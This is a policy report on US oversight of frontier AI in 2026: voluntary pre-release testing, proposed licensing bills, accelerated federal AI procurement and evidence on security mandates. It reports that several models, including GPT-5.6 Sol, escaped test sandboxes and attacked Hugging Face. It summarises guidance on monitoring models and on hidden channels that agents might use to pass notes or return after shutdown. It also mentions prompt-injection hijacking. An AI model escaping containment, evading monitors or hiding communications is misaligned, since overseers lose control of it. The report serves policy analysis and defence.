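A delayed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, reached the public in July, and the government does not appear to have forced any model offline that month. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company did this at the government's request and told officials who was taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes tighter control, with officials approving each customer and about 20 partners at launch. General release followed on July 9. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, called it the first general release of a US frontier model cleared through a government access process.

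OpenAI described a request and cited no legal directive. A rival had lost two products overnight two weeks earlier, so the request may have been difficult to refuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. The order allows joint selection of early partners but does not mention officials approving customers one by one, and the framework it called for did not yet exist.

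### The August framework

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, a White House official told reporters. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes cybersecurity assessments that gauge what a model could do in an attack before its wider release. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had read them or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It had not published the text by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there was no sign of a public version as of December 5, 2026.

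Lau and colleagues cite a report that the White House sent the laboratories a draft of the framework in late July and asked for comments. On August 4, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, reviewed the framework at the White House. 高 reported that those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so "finalized" may overstate how settled it was. The national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together, with no single official in charge.

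There is no public list of companies that have joined, and attending a meeting does not commit a company to anything. An agency therefore cannot look up whether the developer of a model it wants to buy takes part.

Officials also told the companies that they would not, for now, test open-weight models. On security grounds alone, a check before release is worth more for open models, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours. A possible defence of the policy is that closed models reach dangerous abilities first, so testing them gives some warning of what open models will be able to do a few months later.

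Companies have publicly signed a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred new term for AI. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it with Trump on September 29. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members that supervises the rest. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

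In early December the White House set deadlines for these commitments. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, citing Reuters, reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to set minimum internal standards and convene the board committee by January 31, 2027. The order's benchmark is only about cyber capabilities, but the accord also covers biological and chemical risks and models that break into systems unintentionally.

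### Guidance for test environments

A model can also do harm while its developer is testing it, before any review for release. Several companies' models escaped from their test environments (sandboxes) over the summer, and in October CISA, the NSA and CAISSI, a Commerce Department centre for AI standards, published voluntary joint guidance on securing such environments. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the government's most detailed advice on the subject.

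The agencies recommend technical limits on what a model can reach from inside the sandbox, plus outside monitoring to catch it using tools or privileges it should not have. They say testers should search for hidden channels that agents could use to leave one another notes or return after a shutdown. They also want companies to write policies on when to take a model or test offline, senior executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and developers to be more open to independent auditors.

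The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor the model being tested, and advise companies to try out their controls with both people and AI before using them. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that frontier developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems for this monitoring, because the tests produce more data than people can read. Following the advice would therefore mean hiring people or running fewer tests, and a company competing with rivals may be reluctant to do either. Congress could make the guidance compulsory, or a large buyer could write it into a contract, but neither appears to have happened as of December 5, 2026.

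### The bills before Congress

On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups including ARI (2026) asked the Senate to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards. The groups welcomed the companies' voluntary transparency but wrote that it reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Three main bills would replace or add to the voluntary review, but none is law as of December 5, 2026.

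The oldest proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The bill would make developers of the most capable models disclose details of them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and open their work to review by independent organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license those organisations. The commerce secretary could restrict or suspend a company's development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that defied the order could face civil or criminal penalties (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

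To meet the threshold for "catastrophic" in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A leak of benefits files that cost $200 million would not meet it, so agencies would still need contract terms for the failures they are most likely to see.

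Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it contains no binding federal safety standards. It would still bind companies, as management-based rules do. Companies would have to submit to outside evaluation, but the government would not set in advance how safe a model has to be.

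Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create the licensing system that section 3 rules out. Independent organisations would evaluate an advanced model, and the developer would need approval before releasing it. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would formalise what the administration already does. The Act would at least replace a confidential letter with a procedure set by Congress.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the strictest proposal. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. The earlier tests matter because a model can escape from a laboratory before its developer applies for a release licence. The government would also set safety standards and could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. Developers would be liable for unintended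 actions that their models take against third parties.

| | Voluntary review | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Nothing | Undergo outside evaluation | Get approval before release | Meet government safety standards |
| Who tests | Government agencies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
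| Government's power to stop a model | None under the order; Commerce used export law in June | Can block dangerous models | Can refuse approval | Can block release and order emergency halts |
| Position on December 5, 2026 | Framework finished, text secret | Bill with no Republican backer | Bill with no Republican backer | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. Eighteen months is a long delay given how quickly models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat Zero Energy, but less than five months after its public release, AISI reported that two successors had.

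None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. But the package that Obernolte and Trahan were promoting in the summer would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. Narrower bills include the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a working way to shut down their most advanced systems, and Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which would set up testing before deployment but leave incident reporting voluntary.

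Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which probably helps the stricter proposals, but Trump could still veto them.

### What the companies want

The large developers disagree about what should replace the current arrangement. After the June order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to Rozenshtein, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar argument in an essay days before the order and wanted the decision to be based on outside assessment. The company also opposes overriding state safety laws with a weaker federal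 one, 高 reports.

OpenAI wants one national standard to replace the states' separate laws. Earlier in 2026 it published a blueprint for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists the blueprint's main requirements as evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate". The gate would apparently require a company to meet the security requirements before it could sell to the government, so the benefits agency would not have to decide for itself whether to demand test results from bidders. It would also bind developers through government purchasing, without requiring everyone else to get a licence.

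The institute objects that these requirements depend on evaluation methods and other groundwork that nobody has produced yet. If the government bought only from companies with an approved audit, no company could qualify until somebody defined the audit. The government would have to write the evaluation methods first, then define the audits, and only then require them for procurement.

Google proposes an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models themselves and argue that open-weight models increase competition and help defenders.

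### The case for keeping the review voluntary

The missing methods are also a good reason not to make the review compulsory now. A licensing office would have to tell dangerous models from acceptable ones, and the Fable dispute shows how hard that is. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, so it believes a rule that treated any narrow jailbreak as grounds for removal would stop nearly all new releases. Officials can change a bad test quickly in a voluntary process, but if Congress had written the same test into law, changing it could take years.

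OpenAI argues that government control of access keeps the best tools away from the people who would use them for defence. This is another form of the delay problem, and it partly affects agencies themselves, since section 2 of the order is meant to get the same models to their security teams. Trump has a related worry, that America will lose its lead, though this is harder to test. He also suspects the companies' motives, and asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that Congress should not rush AI legislation.

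Compulsory review would also reach only some developers. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, such as chip shipments that inspectors can trace by serial number. Software has few such chokepoints. A US licence would bind American companies but not a foreign laboratory that publishes its model weights for anyone to download. Some critics also fear that a licensing office would favour the government's political allies.

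Supporters of voluntary review can also argue that companies may show officials more of an unfinished model if the officials cannot punish them for what they find. The June order has weakened that argument. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House in practice runs a system of "soft compliance", since a company cannot refuse once officials decide that its model threatens national security. A developer that expects this may share less, or join the review only to avoid a letter like Anthropic's. Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington intends to switch models on and off, Congress must set the standards and the process.

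Agencies could give the voluntary review more weight without any new law by asking bidders whether they had offered their model for government testing and preferring those that had. Agencies might learn little beyond whether a bidder had offered its model, because the order gives buyers no right to see the results.

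## What do policies that speed up government AI adoption do to security rules?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two AI models offline while other parts of the US government were trying to give as many officials as possible access to such models. Their main tool is OneGov, a GSA programme of government-wide discounts. Under the deal announced in OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025), each executive-branch agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. In September 2026 GSA estimated that its AI agreements had expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) reports that more than one million government employees have access to ChatGPT.

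Both figures count people who can log in, some of whom may never do so. GSA's figure is also well above the federal civilian workforce of about two million, so it presumably includes military staff or counts some people under more than one agreement.

OpenAI's new OneGov agreement runs from October 1, 2026, to the end of 2028. It drops the usual fee of $15 per user per month, halves the price of usage, and extends the offer to state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI estimates that this brings the eligible workforce to about 23 million. Buying in bulk can help security because the agreement includes GSA's AI terms, which give a small agency some protection for its data without negotiation.

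Five federal policies do most of the work of speeding up adoption, and they affect security requirements in different ways.

| Policy | What it changes | What happens to the security requirement |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-26-05 (January 2026) | Who decides what software suppliers must prove | The government-wide requirement ends, and each agency head writes a replacement |
| FedRAMP 20x (since March 2025) | The evidence that a cloud service is secure | It stays, but suppliers prove it differently |
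| FedRAMP's AI priority (August 2025) | The order in which services get reviewed | It stays, and some AI services meet it sooner |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | How fast defence and intelligence agencies bring in models | Older AI rules end at once, with replacements due within 90 to 120 days |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | How much freedom agencies have in using AI | Minimum practices cover high-impact uses, unless an official waives them |

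### The attestation form becomes optional

Until January 2026, agencies had to collect a signed attestation from a software producer before deploying its product. In it, the producer stated that it followed secure development practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, such as controlling who can change the source code and looking for flaws before release. M-26-05 cancelled that requirement.

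Besides its complaint about paperwork, OMB argued that the old process kept agencies from writing requirements suited to their own risks and ignored insecure hardware. The hardware criticism is fair, and agencies must now have assurance policies for both hardware and software. But OMB could have covered hardware without dropping the software form.

Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and each agency head remains responsible for the security of both. Agencies can decide whether to ask a producer for a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a program. This list is useful if attackers start exploiting a flaw in a common file-reading library, for example, because an agency with three days to fix the flaw must first find out which of its products contain the library.

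Suppliers' lawyers expect the change to make selling to the government harder. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* warns that suppliers can no longer rely on a single federal framework and will have to track each agency's demands. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, expects the "ad hoc approach" to create more uncertainty. Agencies can already differ on whether to require bills of materials for software. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September tells its offices to obtain them for commercial software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, while a civilian agency may decide not to ask for them. The Pentagon often had its own rules before M-26-05, though, and Mayer Brown acknowledged that the practical effect was not yet clear.

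It is hard to say how much the repeal has weakened security. Usually nobody checked an attestation in advance, so a careless producer could sign one anyway. But a producer that knowingly lied risked a fraud claim, and an agency that no longer asks for a signature loses that deterrent. A large department may write something better than the form, but a small one with few security staff may ask for nothing, which would free its suppliers from the security requirement as well as the paperwork.

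The benefits agency would lose little information about its chatbot's model, because the form covered how a producer writes software, not where the training data came from or how easily a hidden instruction could hijack the model.

### FedRAMP 20x changes the evidence

GSA announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. Under the older process, a supplier writes a long description of how it meets each control, and an assessor checks the description against the service. Under 20x, the supplier shows that it meets Key Security Indicators, short statements of what a secure service should achieve, and uses automated checks where it can.

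Suppose one indicator requires every administrator to use a second login step. In the older process, the supplier might describe its policy and the assessor might look at a sample of accounts. Under 20x, a script could check every account each day and record any that failed. The Pentagon, which has suspended outside assessments under the contractor programme CMMC, objected that an assessment covers only one point in time. Daily checks would answer that objection. But if the script's author forgot an outside support company's accounts, the check would pass every day while those accounts stayed exposed.

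FedRAMP tested the approach in two pilots. FedRAMP's *Timeline* lists 26 submissions in the first pilot and an initial 12 authorizations at the low level, or 46%. In the second, 14 submissions led to an initial 8 authorizations at the moderate level, or 57%. FedRAMP expected further authorizations from both. It opened the second pilot only to services that had passed the first, AI services on its priority list, and a few critical tools, so the higher rate is weak evidence of how an ordinary supplier would do.

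FedRAMP's pilots were not always quick. In August 2025 GSA said the first pilot had shortened authorization "from months to a few weeks". The second opened on November 18, 2025, and its first authorizations came on March 6, 2026, more than 15 weeks later. FedRAMP completed a record 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025 and cleared its backlog. The first pilot produced only 12 initial authorizations, so most of the increase must have come through the older process.

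None of these numbers measures security. A useful comparison would put the same service through both processes and count the flaws each found, but FedRAMP has published no such test. In its review of the second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) praises the new approach for freeing security teams from "performative security", though it was judging its own programme. It also reports that assessors were unclear about how deep and how broad their testing had to be. This is probably the most important finding of the pilots, because two assessors could pass the same indicator after very different amounts of work. FedRAMP concluded that assessors needed more guidance. It also found that reviews went faster when an assessor had already examined the code behind a supplier's automated checks. Examining that code is also a good way to catch a script that skips some accounts.

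FedRAMP began a third phase in April 2026 and has been preparing rules to open 20x to suppliers in general. Whether the security requirement stays as strict as before will depend largely on how thorough FedRAMP requires testing to be.

### A faster queue for chatbots

On August 18, 2025, FedRAMP began to give priority to AI services that offer "conversational AI engines" for routine use by federal workers. The heads of agencies' IT departments, who meet as the Chief Information Officers Council, had asked for this. According to FedRAMP (2025), a service must meet all five of these criteria:

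- It has the features a large organisation needs, which are single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of user accounts, access based on a person's role, and real-time analytics.
- It guarantees to keep customers' data separate and protected. Anything a model learns from training on a customer's data must stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.
- At least five of the 24 largest agencies want it, or the council specifically recommends it.
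- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Schedule of pre-negotiated contracts.
- It can meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of joining the list.

A service that meets these criteria moves up the queue and its supplier gets extra help from FedRAMP, but the service must still go through the security review. Two of the criteria directly affect security. Role-based access could limit which files a caseworker's chatbot can open, and separation keeps one agency's data from reaching another. None of the five criteria measures how the model behaves under attack.

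OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. FedRAMP expected it to finish a low-level authorization by early November 2025. OpenAI announced its moderate-level authorization on April 27, 2026, about eight months after the priority scheme began.

GSA acknowledged that the focus on AI would affect the timelines of the FedRAMP team's other projects, so suppliers of other products, such as intrusion detection tools, could have waited longer while reviewers worked on chatbots. FedRAMP also promised to help suppliers after authorization "to encourage adoption", which gives it some reason to want the products it reviews to pass.

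### NSPM-11 and its deadlines

The White House has used deadlines to speed up adoption by defence and intelligence agencies. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, directs agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay".

White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets two main deadlines, 90 and 120 days after signing.

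| Due date | What agencies had to produce |
|---|---|
| September 3, 2026 | A policy for governing AI in national security systems; an updated directive on autonomous weapons; a classified annex; a plan for secure computing facilities, including a range for testing AI |
| October 3, 2026 | Purchasing processes that bring in the most advanced models rapidly from several suppliers; baseline AI security practices; standard test methods; partnerships to help companies protect their models |

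Trump's memorandum also immediately rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI policy for the national security agencies, along with its associated guidance. Officials had 90 days to issue the new government-wide AI governance policy, and until they did, the agencies had only their own internal AI policies. The ordinary cybersecurity rules for classified systems did not change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that Trump revoked some of Biden's restrictions.

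The faster purchasing process and the baseline security practices were due on the same day, and the memorandum does not require agencies to wait for the practices before bringing in a model. White House officials also have to review the practices and test methods before publication. An agency could therefore have begun using a new model under the new purchasing process while the security baseline was still in draft.

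As of December 5, 2026, there was no public confirmation that the agencies had met or missed any of these deadlines. Some of the results would be hard to see from outside, since the annex is classified and agencies may publish the test methods only "where appropriate". The NSA and two other agencies published guidance on October 16, 13 days after the second deadline. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes it as ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train and test AI agents, which doesn't fit a baseline for national security agencies.

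Changes in purchasing are easier to see. The CIA has overhauled how it buys commercial technology and set up a single contact office for companies, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). The NSA planned to start reorganising in October around new mission centres, including one for AI. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency would "take smart risks" and make corrections as it went.

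Trump also ordered agencies to use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This adds a security requirement that would protect an intelligence agency if a supplier, or a hacker using the supplier's access, tried to replace its model overnight. It could also slow repairs, because a developer that found its model obeying hidden instructions might need the agency's approval before retraining it. A contract could avoid this by approving urgent security fixes in advance.

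Buying from several suppliers involves a similar trade-off. An agency with two models can keep working if one goes offline, as Anthropic's did a week after Trump signed the memorandum. But it also has to connect both to its files, test them and monitor them, which creates more places where a mistake could let an attacker in.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that the national security memorandum NSPM-11 shifts the priority from governance to speed. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked in a letter whether 90 days to update the weapons directive allowed enough time for analysis, and warned that foreign adversaries could manipulate "hastily fielded systems". The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), argues that the memorandum gives only lip service to civil liberties.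 The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles, including those on security and testing, into contract requirements. That could give suppliers more security duties than they had before.

Evidence from the Pentagon gives some reason for doubt. In 2021 it issued six nonbinding tenets for responsible AI, which call for verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on a survey of officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for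 "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most of the ten had at least begun to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

The sample is small, but the GAO also found a staffing problem that would affect every project. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines was authorized to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three of the positions by February 2026, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. A deadline for writing new baseline practices would not provide the staff needed to explain and check them.

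### M-25-21 leaves much to each agency

OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets general AI policy for civilian agencies. It directs them to remove barriers to using AI and also requires minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for example when it would seriously obstruct critical work.

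Much therefore depends on what counts as high-impact. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) definition follows OMB's memorandum. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as civil rights, privacy, access to government services or critical infrastructure.

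The benefits chatbot could fall on either side of that line. If caseworkers read every file themselves and use the chatbot only to tidy up their letters, its output is probably not a principal basis for any decision. If they are busy and decide claims from its summaries, it probably is, even though the product and instructions are the same. The agency would have to watch how its staff work to know which applies.

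Even an accurate label is a poor guide to security, because the definition depends on the consequences of the AI's output, while an attacker may care more about what the AI can reach. An assistant that writes code for the agency's network team might make no decisions about citizens and so be exempt from the minimum practices, but hijacking it could be far more useful to an attacker than hijacking a letter-writing tool. The ordinary FISMA process still covers both, so the code assistant would need an authorization to operate.

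Agencies' own AI rules can be looser in some ways and stricter in others. DHS recently let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses. The waiver power does not cover law, regulation or government-wide policy, so it does not by itself let the officer waive OMB's minimum practices. DHS also narrowed its rule on mandatory human oversight to high-impact uses. The old rule covered AI used for significant or final agency decisions and AI that affected safety or rights. DHS still bans denying government benefits solely on the basis of AI output.

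### How GPT-5.6 reached agencies

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is an example of how these policies work together. Its most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was among the models that escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The GPT-5.6 models reached federal agencies the same month. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that federal customers had access one day after the July 9 public release, and staff at the Department of Health and Human Services got the models in late July. However, the outlet's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* places their arrival in government weeks after the attack.

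OpenAI did not need a new authorization for GPT-5.6 because it offered the models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which had received its moderate-level FedRAMP 20x authorization in April. A source told Nextgov/FCW that a FedRAMP certification applies to the cloud service listed on the programme's marketplace.

At the time of the authorization, GPT-5.5 was the most powerful model OpenAI offered agencies. According to OpenAI (2026), agencies can review information including the assessment's boundaries, the evidence for the Key Security Indicators, the features the authorization supports and how security duties are divided between OpenAI and its customers. An agency could use this information to learn how OpenAI runs the service that holds its data. The assessment could not have examined GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released more than two months later.

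FedRAMP had also not assessed the OpenAI test environment where the attack began, when the models broke out of it, because the authorization covered a service that OpenAI sells. That boundary makes sense if the aim is to protect government data, since the test environment had no reason to hold any. But it also means that an agency could read the whole FedRAMP package without learning how carefully OpenAI contains its most capable models.

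Federal officials had considered GPT-5.6 itself before its public launch. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026), the launch followed federal approval. But agencies had no right to see the results of any government testing, so an agency that relied on the FedRAMP authorization would have had to run its own tests of the model.

Agencies might also have had little warning of GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it adds features to the authorized service by sending notices of significant changes. If it had treated the model as a "transformative" change under FedRAMP's 2025 notification standard, it would have had to notify agencies at least 30 business days ahead, by late May, about a month before it announced the model. If it treated the model as "adaptive", it could have told them as late as July 24. OpenAI has not published its classification,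 but the dates fit the adaptive category better. Contracts that include GSA's clause now require notice of changes, but the clause took effect only in October.

The July attack did not noticeably slow the government's purchases. On July 23, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said of companies that approached security that way, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". There is no public sign that FedRAMP reopened ChatGPT Enterprise's authorization, and seven weeks later GSA, which houses FedRAMP, announced the new 27-month agreement with OpenAI. This may have been reasonable, since a chatbot that summarises documents for health officials has none of the tools the models had in the cyber test, and no outside attacker had broken into the service. But the reasons are not public, so an agency cannot tell whether officials weighed the attack or relied only on an authorization that did not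 cover it.

A full review of every new model would be impractical. If reviewing GPT-5.6 had taken 15 weeks, as the first authorizations in the second 20x pilot did, agencies would have received it in late October. By then OpenAI was offering governments its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Delay would also have kept newer models from the government's security teams. OpenAI's September agreement gives every verified government entity half-price access to Daybreak Blue, its service for cyber defenders.

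A shorter test of the model alone would avoid most of that delay. GSA or FedRAMP could run a standard set of attacks on each new version, such as letters with hidden instructions and requests to open files outside a user's permissions, and give the results to every agency that uses the service. Each agency would still have to check how it connected the chatbot to its own files.

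## Have binding rules made government systems more secure?

How much a government loses by loosening a security rule depends on what the rule was achieving. AI rules are too new to show this, since GSA's clause has been in force for less than seven weeks. The record is longer for ordinary software, where rules cover repair deadlines, yearly audits, contractors' promises and cloud authorizations. But nobody has counted the breaches these rules prevented. Researchers and auditors instead measure things that should make a breach less likely, such as how quickly an agency repairs a known flaw, and several of these researchers and auditors have a stake in the result.

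### Deadlines for exploited flaws

In 2015 federal agencies sometimes took 200 to 300 days to fix a flaw, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021). CISA's predecessor responded with a directive on critical flaws. Directive 22-01 followed in November 2021, with a public catalogue of exploited flaws and deadlines for fixing them. Only federal civilian agencies have to meet the deadlines, which allows a rough comparison between them and organisations that can see the same catalogue but aren't bound by it.

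Three datasets help compare federal agencies with other organisations. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by CISA officials Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley (2023), compares the agencies with state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had volunteered for CISA's scanning service. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) uses scans of the internet-facing systems of more than a million organisations by Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on scans of more than 13,000 organisations, but its repair figures do not separate federal agencies from the rest.

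| Measure | Agencies bound by the directive | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more (Goldstein and colleagues) | 72% | 31% |
| Critical flaws with a one-week deadline that were fixed on time (Edwards) | 53.6% | 34.2% |
| Listed flaws fully repaired, 2024 and 2025 (Verizon) | No separate figure | 38%, then 26%, for all organisations |

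The bound agencies did better in both comparisons. Edwards reports that they fixed 63% more listed flaws by the deadline than everyone else. In absolute terms, the average gap was about 15 percentage points. The agencies still missed nearly half of the one-week deadlines for critical flaws, under a directive that did not penalise lateness.

CISA's figures need similar care because its post gives no starting levels, and if the agencies started out much worse than the volunteers, they may have had easier gains to make. If half of all listed flaws in both groups had originally stayed open for 45 days or more, a 72% fall would bring the agencies down to 14%, and a 31% fall would bring the volunteers down to about 35%. In that case, if the volunteers show what would have happened without the directive, it would account for roughly 20 of the agencies' 36 percentage points of improvement.

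According to The Record's *CISA*, Goldstein also told Congress that agencies' exposure through listed flaws on internet-facing systems fell by 79% between fiscal 2022 and 2023, even though the catalogue had grown. That figure has no comparison group.

Other factors could also explain part of the gap. Edwards found that larger organisations repair listed flaws faster, and federal agencies tend to be large. Edwards also suspects that CISA leaves out flaws that are unlikely to affect agencies, so the catalogue may suit their software better than other organisations'. Besides setting a deadline, CISA could see the flaws in 102 agencies' systems through a shared dashboard, and Goldstein warned in the same testimony that a significant budget cut would end that visibility. The measured effect therefore reflects both the deadline and the monitoring, and it predates the recent cuts at CISA.

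Organisations not bound by the directive also improved. ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that the average number of listed flaws on the internet-facing systems of infrastructure operators in CISA's scanning service had fallen since 2022. But enrolment had grown by 201% in two years, so the average may have fallen partly because newcomers had fewer flaws. These volunteers are probably more careful than most organisations and use the same public list, so a comparison with them would understate the directive's effect. On balance, the deadlines and monitoring probably sped up repairs, though by less than the 72% figure suggests.

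### The limits of a deadline

Verizon's figures suggest a limit to what any deadline can achieve. The number of listed flaws that the median organisation had to patch rose from 11 in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and the median time to patch one completely rose from 32 days to 43. A larger dataset, which counts every affected machine separately, grew from 68.7 million cases in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025. In every year, between 60% and 70% of cases were still open after a week, regardless of the volume or the organisation's experience. Verizon suggests that this might be close to a natural speed limit for repairs.

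The security company Qualys supplied that larger dataset. Its article *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) argues that no added staff, tools or process can close the gap and that organisations need automated repair, which Qualys sells. The same data look less bleak over a month. In 2022, 45% of cases (31 million of 68.7 million) were still open after 28 days, compared with 27% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Organisations seem able to improve their results over a month, even if those for the first week have barely changed.

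Directive 26-04 may fit these limits better than its predecessor, because it keeps the three-day deadline for a small group of flaws and lets most others wait. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said the agency avoided a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that agencies could meet, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) accepts CISA's reasoning but points out that a binding order now lets agencies leave a class of known flaws in government systems with no fixed repair date. That could be risky if AI makes low-priority flaws easier to attack, and Verizon's data, which end in November 2025, predate the strongest current models.

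### What auditors find

The directive requires one measurable thing, but FISMA requires each agency to run a whole security programme, and agencies have a poor record of doing so. Inspectors general score the programmes on a five-step scale. To count as effective, a programme must reach at least the fourth step, "managed and measurable", where staff collect data on whether their controls work. According to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*, 18 of 23 large civilian agencies fell short in 2021, and 15 did in 2022, eight years after Congress passed the act.

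Agencies bound by the same law received widely different ratings for fiscal 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services, whose staff received GPT-5.6 in July 2026, failed for the sixth year in a row, according to its inspector general's office, HHS OIG. It reached the third step on the core measures but only the lowest, "ad hoc", on the supplemental ones. The Small Business Administration fell below the standard in nine of ten areas. Its inspector general found that it had written policies but not consistently applied them, according to a passage quoted by FedScoop, and SBA OIG's *Report 26-10* (2026) adds that it had regressed in three areas. The Environmental Protection Agency reached the fourth step on 19 of 25 measures, according to EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026).

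The ratings do not establish whether anyone has broken into an agency's systems or could do so, and agencies and inspectors general told GAO that some of the measures were not useful. Still, the fourth step matters a great deal for AI, because an agency that does not measure whether its ordinary controls work is unlikely to measure how often a planted letter hijacks its chatbot.

FISMA also gives auditors little power over an agency that disagrees with them, though inspectors general can repeat a finding the next year. ExecutiveGov reports that an audit of the Department of Veterans Affairs made 19 recommendations, many about problems that earlier audits had flagged, and that the department did not concur.

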